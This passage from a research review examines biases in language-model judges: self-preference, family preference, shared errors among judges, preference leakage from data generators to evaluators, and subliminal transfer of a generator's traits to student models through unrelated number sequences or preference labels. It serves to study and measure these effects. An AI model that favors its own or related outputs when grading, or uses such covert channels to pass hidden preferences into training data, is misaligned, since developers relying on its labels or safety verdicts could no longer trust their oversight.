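The smallest Qwen judge had indeed chosen as if at random. On the open-ended questions from *Beyond the Surface*, it picked its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers just as often. The 14B and 32B judges picked their own inferior answers more often than other models', by 9.2 and 11.9 percentage points. So the larger judges favored themselves more than the smallest one did, at least when their own answer was worse, which is the reverse of the pattern in the uncorrected figures.

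The substitution could also remove some real bias. If the substitute answer comes from a related model, it may share the judge's style, and any preference for that style becomes part of the baseline. The remaining 10% is therefore better evidence of a judge's preference for its own text than of a preference for text from its model family.

### Judges that disfavor themselves

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures self-preference by comparing answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 models to 100 questions, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. Each judge then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models, and a vote counted only if the judge picked the same answer in both orders. The team took the rate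 at which the judge picked its own answer and subtracted the rate at which it picked a designated answer in pairs where it had written neither.

The results ranged from +30.7 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −22.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight judges significantly favored their own answers and nine significantly disfavored them, so a developer can't assume that every judge is biased in the same direction. Some of the judges that disfavored their own answers could barely distinguish good answers from bad ones, but Claude passed a test of that ability with 84% accuracy.

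The exact sizes of these preferences are less reliable. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points when scoring the same answer, so many pairs of answers scored within 0.25 points of each other were probably not equal in quality. The baseline also doesn't remove a judge's general style preferences, though it was partly meant to. Either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs that the judge decides consistently, whatever style it favors. A judge that favors lists no matter who wrote them, and writes many itself, would still appear to prefer its own answers.

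Yang and colleagues reduced judges' bias toward their own writing by having them choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. The bias fell by an average of 31.5% across four biased judges. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less on average.

### Comparing several judges on the same answers

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used a fully crossed design, in which every judge evaluates every candidate. Four judges compared text from four model families on 194 prompts, with six pairings and both presentation orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own text, so the study measures family preference, a tendency to favor text from related models.

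The table gives each family's share of wins, with ties counted as half a win. The differences were calculated before rounding.

| Candidate family | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

With the candidate held fixed, the Qwen and Yi judges favored their own families equally. Looking at one judge at a time would have been misleading, because all the judges together rated Qwen's answers the best and Yi's the worst. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% and the other families an average of 46.0%, which looks like a strong bias. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%, which looks fair.

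Adding two human annotators' verdicts to a statistical model to control for quality left the family effect about the same size. The annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so this correction could still have missed small differences in quality.

The average difference of 6.7 points overstates how far a judge departs from neutrality, because the other three judges favor their own families and so mark the candidate down. On average, a judge gave its own family 55.1% of wins, while a neutral judge would give it 50%. If a reward model trained on such labels could recognize the family's style, it would learn to score that style about 0.2 higher, since log(0.551/0.449) ≈ 0.2. This bonus is small but would apply to every comparison between families.

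The order of the answers had a larger effect. Swapping them reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs overall and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Random error can't explain Gemma's rate, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability *p* in either order would reverse its verdict with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never above 0.5. Gemma's verdicts must have depended on position, so a developer who asked it only once per pair would mostly be recording which answer came first.

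Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied a crossed design to newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the measure is

bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from its author)

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and all eight showed this tendency. They include Claude Sonnet 5, whose predecessor disfavored itself in the equal-quality test, though the two tests also used different tasks and measures.

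The evidence closest to synthetic dialogue comes from the same study. Each model played a doctor in 200 conversations with a patient simulated by Mistral Small, and the judges ranked the doctors. Self-preference was smaller here, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and didn't clearly depend on whether the judge saw two turns or eight. A judge that filters simulated counseling sessions could therefore favor sessions where it played the counselor.

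### What the judges are responding to

A crossed design controls for differences in quality that all judges recognize, but not for differences in what each judge counts as quality. For example, a model may make the same factual error when judging as when answering, just as a reward model may share errors with its base model, and it may rank its own answer highly because of that error. This would look like self-preference even if the model neither recognized its own text nor favored its style.

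Familiarity is another possible explanation. Models assign higher probability to text like their own, and judges may score predictable text higher. In Awuni and colleagues' data, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token as text from other families. Adding predictability to their statistical model reduced the effect of shared family by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof, because something else could make an answer both easier to predict and more highly rated by the judge.

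Rewriting the answers also reduces the bias, which suggests that style contributes. In *Beyond the Surface*, Llama 3.1 8B favored its own answers 18.7 points more than the reference verdicts did. That gap fell to 7.2 points when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers in the same "attractive" style. Some bias remained, which may be because content also matters or because the rewriting kept some of the original style.

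Familiarity would also explain why judges favor model-written text in general. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models, and removed all information about who wrote them. Human readers rated the models' stories significantly higher on only two of 11 qualities. A language-model judge rated the models' stories higher on all 11 and gave every model-written story a perfect score for originality.

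The judge also gave lower scores to less predictable stories. This fits the familiarity explanation, but the same correlation would appear if human stories were less predictable and the judge scored them lower for another reason. Either way, a filter built on such a judge could discard the human-sounding dialogues that a safety classifier needs most.

The self-recognition explanation requires a judge to favor a text because it has identified the text as its own, not just because the text is familiar. The linear relationship that Panickssery and colleagues found is consistent with this, but a judge could also recognize and prefer the same summaries because they are predictable to it. Self-recognition doesn't easily explain why judges favor text from models in their own family, unless they mistake that text for their own.

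*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models choose story elements from the same list of 200 sentences. Each model made 30 selections of 20 sentences. The same models then scored all 300 selections on a 7-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. The selections were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model made them about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

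Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but most judges also liked Kimi's selections. To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted the model

score = constant + β × (1 if the selection is the judge's own) + judge + selector + selection

where the last three terms absorb how severe the judge is, how good the selector is, and what is particular to the selection. With all ten judges, β was 0.181, which was statistically significant. After the team excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, it fell to 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

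There was a good reason to exclude judges here, though exclusions can be a way to get a desired result. A judge that scores everything alike won't mark down its own weak selections, which looks like favoritism when other judges mark them down. The team also ran an analysis that kept all ten judges and let β vary between them. They found no significant self-preference on average, but the judges differed widely, so an average near zero may combine some that favor themselves with others that do the opposite.

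This result weakens the case that judges prefer their own writing for reasons other than its wording. It provides less evidence about whether they prefer familiar wording, because the experiment was designed to remove that familiarity. Predictable phrasing could still cause the bias in ordinary text.

Explicit labels had a clearer effect. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt described it as their own than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, regardless of who had made it. For six of the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores above those given without a label, and the "other model" label lowered them. When the team repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility, so the labels don't simply make judges more generous.

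Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the models' names slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 places. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the effect of the "own" label, because a judge that reads "GPT-5.6 Sol" above an answer may not connect the name with itself, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous. Training pipelines should therefore leave authorship out of the judge's prompt, especially when a model reviews a draft it has just written.

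### Judges that make the same mistakes

A developer might try to avoid self-preference by using a judge from another company and leaving the generator's model family out of the panel. This helps with a bias toward that family's style, but not with mistakes that the judge and the generator share.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts that agreement:

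κ = (*observed* − *expected*) / (1 − *expected*)

For multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. With accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and *k* options per question, that is

*expected* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1)

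Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models with that accuracy would agree on about 65.3% of the questions. If these two agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A κ of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means that they agree less often. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement, which they did not in an older measure of shared errors.

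Goel and colleagues used 8,707 difficult questions from a standard benchmark. They measured how similarly models erred on the multiple-choice version, then had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made errors similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the 7B Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the 7B Qwen model was right on 41% of the multiple-choice questions and Llama on 51%.

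After the team controlled for accuracy, similarity still correlated with every judge's scores, with coefficients from 0.35 to 0.65. The correlation tended to be weaker for larger judges. It doesn't establish a cause, but one plausible cause is that a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. This bias can occur without a preference for any style, and hiding the author or rewriting the text won't remove it.

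A judge from a different developer may not be independent either. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, pairing only models of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. These models predate the current generation, so the trend may have changed. The team couldn't say what caused the trend, though it was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

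Similarity also affects how much a model gains from another model's labels. In 12 pairings of a small labeling model with a larger student, tested on 15 language tasks, the student improved more when the two models' initial mistakes were less similar. Controlling for the difference in accuracy weakened this relationship, but it remained significant. Labels from a dissimilar model can correct errors that the student would otherwise keep.

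Errors shared by several judges can make a wrong safety label look well supported. Suppose a policy forbids access to anyone else's devices without permission, and a schoolteacher asks how to get into her hospitalized sister's router. Judge models from three companies might all classify the request as a family emergency and label it "harmless". A developer who sends only disputed cases to human reviewers would miss the error. Also reviewing a random sample of the unanimous cases could reveal it.

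## Preference leakage from data generators to judges

A judge can also favor a model from another company and family if that model was trained on text that the judge or a related model wrote. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage* and measured it with three models that served as both generators and judges. In four of the six main comparisons, the judges clearly favored the models trained on their own text. The other two, both between GPT-4o and Llama, showed almost no effect. The experiment measured general chat quality, so applying the results to safety data is an inference.

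### Generators, students and judges

Preference leakage occurs when a judge is connected to the model that generated a student model's training text, and scores the student higher than an equally capable, unconnected judge would. Unlike in self-preference, the judge didn't write the answers it scores. Outsiders may not notice the connection, because developers often don't disclose the source of their training text.

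Li and colleagues tested three relations between generator and judge. The two can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, meaning that a developer trained it from the other's weights or on its output. Or they can belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do, and share much of their design and training data.

Connections between data generators and judges are common. Three popular chatbot tests, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, used GPT-4 as the judge to rank models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which were trained on the output of GPT models.

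### The experiment and its score

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. Li and colleagues trained a copy of Mistral 7B and a copy of Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, producing six student models. They started from the pretrained versions of both because the instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from other models' text.

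They then compared pairs of students built on the same base model, using the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0. The three generators acted as judges and picked the better answer to each question.

Let *W*(*i*, *j*) be the share of wins that judge *j* gives to student *i*, the one that learned from generator *i*. The preference leakage score for generators *i* and *j* simplifies to

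score = ½ [ (*W*(*i*, *i*) − *W*(*i*, *j*)) / (*W*(*i*, *i*) + *W*(*i*, *j*)) + (*W*(*j*, *j*) − *W*(*j*, *i*)) / (*W*(*j*, *j*) + *W*(*j*, *i*)) ]

Each half compares the wins a student gets from its own generator with the wins it gets from the other judge. These win rates are invented:

| | GPT-trained student | Gemini-trained student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT as judge | 60% | 40% |
| Gemini as judge | 45% | 55% |

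The score is ½ (15/105 + 15/95), or about 15%. When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score is roughly the gap between the two judges in percentage points. A given gap produces a higher score when one student is much better. For example, if the judges gave a weak student 25% and 15% of wins, the 10-point gap would produce a score of 15.6%.

Because both judges see the same answers, a difference in quality that both recognize doesn't raise the score much. But the score doesn't show which judge is biased. If people rated the two invented students equal, GPT would be off by 10 points and Gemini by 5. If people agreed with Gemini, GPT's error would account for the whole gap. The score is also zero whenever the judges agree, even if both unfairly favor the same student.

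The averages over the two tests were:

| Generators and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A bias of this size can change which model wins. On AlpacaEval, a Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's answers was compared with one trained on Gemini's. The GPT-4o-trained student won 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge and 36.8% when Gemini was.

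On Arena-Hard, preference leakage was significantly above zero in all four comparisons involving Gemini, but in neither of the two between GPT-4o and Llama. The exact sizes are less certain, since rewording the judges' instructions raised one Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%.

### Why GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no effect

Gemini may have caused most of the leakage. Three people compared answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to their majority verdicts, Gemini favored its students most and Llama favored its students least. *Play Favorites* (2025), which studied direct self-preference, also found that after controlling for quality, GPT and Claude judges favored models from their own families, while Llama judges did not.

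If each judge gave its own student a fixed bonus, the score would be roughly the sum of two bonuses. The Mistral results would then imply bonuses of about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama, so the GPT-4o and Llama bonuses would cancel out.

Later results don't fit this account. Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth generator and judge. With Mistral students, its preference leakage scores were 10.4% when paired with GPT-4o, 11.8% with Gemini and −3.5% with Llama. If the bonuses were fixed, the GPT-4o result would imply a bonus of about 7 points for Claude, and the score with Gemini should have been about 27%.

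The bonus therefore seems to depend on the competing student. If GPT-4o and Llama have similar writing styles, their students will too, and a GPT-4o judge's preference for its own style would help both. The two judges could also favor the same student, which the score can't show. The human check was probably too small to settle this, since a win rate from 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points.

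### What strengthens or weakens the effect

For reasons of cost, Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests only on the Mistral students trained on GPT-4o and Gemini, a comparison with a large effect. They varied the relation between generator and judge:

| Relation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
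| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, the first student became a generator. For example, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers wrote new answers, and the team trained a fresh Mistral model on those. The fresh model's training set contained none of GPT-4o's own answers, but the bias was almost as strong. A developer who avoids GPT's text may therefore still have the leakage if they use an open model trained on it.

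GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the original students in the same-series test, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged them in the different-series test. The different-series judges are older and weaker models, so their judgments may have been noisier. Noise alone pulls the score toward zero, so the 2.8% score is weak evidence that judges from a different series in the generator's model family are safe to use.

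Li and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples but reduced the generator's share to between 10% and 70%, filling the rest with answers from humans or various other models. The leakage score fell as the generator's share fell, but they found no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Adding more generators would therefore reduce leakage but not necessarily eliminate it.

The training method appeared to matter more. The 23.6% score came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the generator's answers. With direct preference optimization, in which the student learns which of two answers to favor, the score was 5.2%. Putting four example answers in the prompt, without training, gave a score of −2.7%.

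However, in the preference test the generators ranked pairs of answers instead of writing them. The lower score may therefore be due more to the absence of their text than to the method. A reward model's training data can be made the same way, with one model supplying only the labels. This result suggests that labels alone carry less of a judge's preferences than full answers do.

Smaller students tended to show slightly more leakage. The average was 26.8% for a Llama 3 student with 1 billion parameters and 23.4% for one with 8 billion. Among Qwen2.5 students, it was highest, at 35.4%, for the 3-billion model, which was neither the smallest nor the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur constantly, such as formatting.

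Leakage was lowest for mathematics, where definite answers left less room for bias, and higher for programming and writing. When GPT-4o sorted the judges' stated reasons into categories, leakage was higher for "fairness and responsibility" than for completeness. The fairness and responsibility category includes whether advice considers potential risks, and is the closest the experiment came to a safety judgment.

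### What the judges respond to

The judges didn't seem able to identify answers from their students, the models trained on data the judges had generated. When Li and colleagues tested them on single answers, the judges correctly classified whether the answer came from their student 41% to 53% of the time. Given two answers, they picked the right one 30% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama scored the 30%, which is far enough below chance that it may have detected a difference but attributed it to the wrong student.

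A small classifier trained on the students' answers identified which of the three generators a student had learned from with 82.4% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. The answers therefore contained traces of their source, and a judge can respond to such traces even if it can't identify the source when asked.

Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning, so they could find out which features mattered. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because the older model was no longer available.

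| Judges | Original | Without style | Without format | Without wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama and Gemini | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT and Llama | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

Style here includes tone and sentence rhythm. Removing it halved the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair but reduced it by less than a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair. Rewriting also puts both students' answers into Qwen's style, so some of each reduction may have little to do with the feature targeted for removal. The remaining leakage could come from features left in place, or from opinions and mistakes that the student learned from the generator and that the judge shares.

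### Which corrections worked

Li and colleagues tested five corrections with GPT-4 as the judge and models such as Vicuna as its students, on comparisons that people had already labeled. They measured how often the judge wrongly picked the related model, minus how often it wrongly picked the other one, so a score of zero would mean it favored neither.

| Correction | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
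| Warning the judge against favoritism | 18.3 |
| Reasoning step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One adjustment for all cases | 20.7 |
| Adjustments estimated from similar cases | 7.3 |

Only the last correction, called contextual calibration, made a large difference, and it requires a separate set of similar comparisons to estimate the bias. Paraphrasing failed, which is surprising given the rewriting experiment. The two tests used different answers and measures, so paraphrasing may work in some settings, but a developer can't assume it will.

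Choosing a judge unrelated to the data generator avoids the need for a correction. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, excludes only judges from the vendor of the model under test. This prevents family preference but not leakage through training data, because a GPT judge could still score a Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's answers. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) uses a stricter rule and excludes the families of both student and generator. Its judges also compare each answer with the source article, since comparing it with the generator's answer would reward imitation.

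*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) similarly uses one judge to supply training labels and another to evaluate the result. It acknowledges that this separation prevents leakage only within the experiment, since the two judges may already have been trained on overlapping text.

### Later tests on generated dialogues

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for leakage in synthetic dialogue and didn't find it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote both sides of 4,000 exchanges between a dental hygiene student and a coach. The team trained Granite and Qwen models to play the coach, using 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of these exchanges. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then graded the results on seven measures.

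If training a model on Claude's text made Claude a more generous judge of that model, Claude's scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew. Of 14 changes, three were significant in that direction and six in the opposite one. On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, the gap by which Claude's scores exceeded GPT's grew by 0.109 for the Qwen model and shrank by 0.053 for the Granite model. No measure showed the predicted change in both models.

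This is weaker evidence against leakage than it may appear, because Claude wrote all the training data in every condition. The experiment varied the amount of Claude's text but not its share, and a model may already have learned Claude's style from the smallest set. No students were trained on another generator's data, the comparison that Li and colleagues relied on. The generator and judge were also different versions of Claude, and Li and colleagues found a much smaller effect for related models than for identical ones.

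Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, found a different advantage for judges that grade conversations they wrote, which is that they rank higher against other judges. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of multi-turn conversations and put a deliberate flaw, such as an invented answer, in one conversation of each pair. Judges had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus wrote the conversations instead, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, while the other judges kept nearly the same order.

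The second set contained only 107 usable pairs, so the exact ranks are uncertain. But a judge's preference for its own style can't easily explain its advantage, because the same model wrote both conversations in each pair. More likely, a model interprets an instruction such as "evade the question" the same way when it writes the flaw and when it looks for it.

### When one family writes and grades safety data

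A safety classifier usually outputs only a label, so a judge has no writing style to favor. The risk is closer to what Tang and colleagues found. If GPT writes and labels the training dialogues, the classifier learns GPT's misreadings of the policy, and if GPT also labels the test set, the test will count those errors as correct.

Leakage in the original sense is more likely to affect models that write text, such as a chatbot trained on generated safety dialogues. For example, a generator might warmly decline to help with a neighbor's router, then list alternatives under headings. A student trained on such replies could learn the tone and the headings but include instructions for resetting that router among the alternatives. A judge related to the generator might pass the reply because it looks like a good refusal. None of these studies tested this, and a dangerous instruction may be conspicuous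 enough to outweigh style.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges give more lenient safety verdicts to related models, and it concerns models from the judge's own company rather than student models trained on the judge's text. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, replaced the one judge of three that came from the same company as the agent. The share of behavior labeled safe changed by at most 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. The other two judges stayed the same, however, and could have hidden a larger effect.

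Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted part of the last message in 50 medical conversations and had four judges decide whether each model's reply handled the gap safely. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, judges still approved replies from their own provider's models more often. For GPT-5.5, the difference was about 10 percentage points, and excluding its own provider's judge changed which model looked safest, though the sample is small. All four judges were also more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, a problem that changing providers wouldn't fix.

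General leniency can also look like favoritism. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) reports that Gemini rated the psychological safety of its own messages 0.99 points higher than GPT and Claude did, on a scale from 0 to 5. But Gemini's scores were about 0.70 points higher across all messages, which implies a gap of about 0.55 on messages it hadn't written. More than half of the apparent favoritism was therefore general leniency.

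Even a real bias may not matter if the candidates differ widely in ability. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested 25 agents in conversations with simulated customers and compared judges' scores with an objective check of whether each task succeeded. Judges from the same family added 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, but the overall ranking still closely matched the objective one. When two agents were nearly equal in ability, the main judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time. A developer choosing between two versions of the same safety-trained chatbot will usually face a similarly close comparison.

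A developer could test for leakage in safety data by adapting the original experiment. They would train two copies of the same base model, each on safety dialogues from a different generator. Both generators would then judge whether each student model's replies were safe or unsafe, and people would label a sample. If each judge missed more harmful replies from its own student than the other judge did, the safety check would have the same bias that Li and colleagues found in judgments of chat quality.

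## Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student trained on a generator's replies can learn the generator's tone because the tone is in the text. Under some conditions, it can also acquire a trait of the generator, such as a preference, from data unrelated to that trait. This effect, called subliminal learning, is real but unreliable, and it is much stronger when the generator and the student start from the same model. The students in the experiments below were chatbots, not safety classifiers or separate reward models.

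### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and several groups have since reproduced it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original method. They told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with random three-digit numbers. They filtered out answers containing anything other than three-digit numbers and separators. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen on 10,000 answers, without the prompt about cats.

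They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favorite animal was, 100 times each. The untrained model mentioned cats in 9.5% of its answers, and the student did so in up to 39.0%. The rate rose from 4.7% to as much as 71.9% for eagles and from 1.3% to 21.4% for owls, but there was no effect for dolphins. Gemma 3 was also susceptible, while Llama 3.1 showed almost no effect.

Other groups also got uneven results. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tested the same kind of prompt on four models, and only Qwen clearly acquired the preferences. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen students named owls 30.7% of the time on average, but with a standard deviation of 15.7 points between runs.

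### Adapter rank and the amount of data

Nief and colleagues trained most of their students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that leaves the model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If *W*₀ is a table of original weights, the model uses

*W* = *W*₀ + (α / *r*) *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two thin tables, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how many independent directions it can have. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 adjusts only 64,000.

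Subliminal learning first strengthened and then weakened as LoRA rank increased. Student models mentioned cats in 10.7% of answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256. The rank with the strongest effect differed between animals, and full fine-tuning did not produce the effect. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA.

Later work overturned much of that conclusion. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the inverted U disappeared, and the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. With 25,800 number sequences, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared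 with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly once the dataset had 500,000 different sequences. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect. Penalizing large changes to the weights strengthened the transfer. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each case, excluding students that had become incoherent, so their results indicate how strong the effect can get, not how strong it would be in an ordinary training run. Still, a developer can't rule out transfer just by avoiding adapters, especially with a dataset as large as *HaloGuard 1.0*'s 1.26 million examples.

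The effect was more consistent in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which Cloud and colleagues trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so the adapter explanation hasn't been tested on those models.

### Matching system prompts

The preference also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model reads before a conversation. Qwen's default prompt states that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues trained and tested students with different prompts, using numbers from a generator that loved wolves. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. The table gives the highest rate at any rank:

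| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | Empty | 13.1% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% |
| ChatGPT | Empty | 13.3% |

The 13.1% in the second row may simply reflect Qwen mentioning wolves more often when it has no system prompt. Students trained with the ChatGPT prompt gave almost the same result when tested with an empty one, so the figure is probably not a weakened form of the effect. Using the same prompt in training and testing doesn't guarantee an effect. With cats, students trained and tested with the ChatGPT prompt never exceeded 1.3%.

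To find out where the preference was stored, Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt. This restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. Switching it on everywhere except at that word restored very little of the effect. The student had apparently tied the preference to text that appeared in every training example.

### How numbers can carry a preference

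A prompt about cats slightly changes which numbers a generator writes. Liu and colleagues measure this with a preference gap, shown here with one neutral prompt for comparison:

gap(*r*) = log P(*r* | cat prompt) − log P(*r* | neutral prompt)

The gap, averaged over the sequences *r* that the cat-loving generator writes, equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two probability distributions. This divergence is positive if the prompt changes the distribution at all, and zero otherwise.

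In an invented example, 7 makes up 10% of the digits under the neutral prompt and 12% under the cat prompt, with the other digits equally common. If the digits are independent, the average gap in log probability is about 0.002 per digit, or 0.063 for a sequence of 30 digits. A typical sequence is then only about 1.07 times as likely under the cat prompt, so nobody could identify its source with confidence. Over 10,000 sequences, the gaps add up to about 630, which is overwhelming evidence for anyone who knows both distributions.

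A student with the same starting weights as the generator would shift its numbers the same way if given the cat prompt. Training teaches it to make that shift without the prompt, and it can pick up a liking for cats in the process. A single sequence's gap barely predicted the effect of training on that sequence, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When Liu and colleagues sorted the sequences into ten groups and trained a student on each, a group's average gap predicted the shift after 200 steps much better, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.85.

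Zur and colleagues propose that number sequences can pass a preference for owls from one model to another because the tokens for "owl" and certain numbers are entangled. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token. It has far more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors overlap, and raising the score of "owl" also raises the scores of some unrelated numbers. A generator that prefers owls therefore writes those numbers more often, and a student that learns to write them also raises its score for "owl".

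Schrodi and colleagues instead emphasize divergent tokens, the few digits in a sequence that would change if the generator preferred a different animal. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when Schrodi's group masked these tokens so that the student didn't learn from them. This is good evidence that the tokens carry the preference. It doesn't explain why learning a few digits should make a student prefer owls, so entanglement could still be part of the answer.

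*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a third account, in which the prompt acts like a single vector added to the model's internal activity and the student learns a similar vector. That could explain why the effect rarely crosses between models, since the same vector would mean something different in another model. But *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) trained such vectors on data from prompted generators and found no reliable transfer, so the mechanism remains unsettled.

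### Labels and scores as carriers

A model that only labels data can also pass on a preference. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an unbiased copy of Qwen wrote five number sequences for each prompt. Another copy, whose prompt told it to love an animal, acted as the judge. The sequence whose probability rose most under the animal prompt became the preferred response, and the one whose probability rose least became the rejected one.

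One student trained on these pairs, and another trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The first student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second did on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas, which is about chance.

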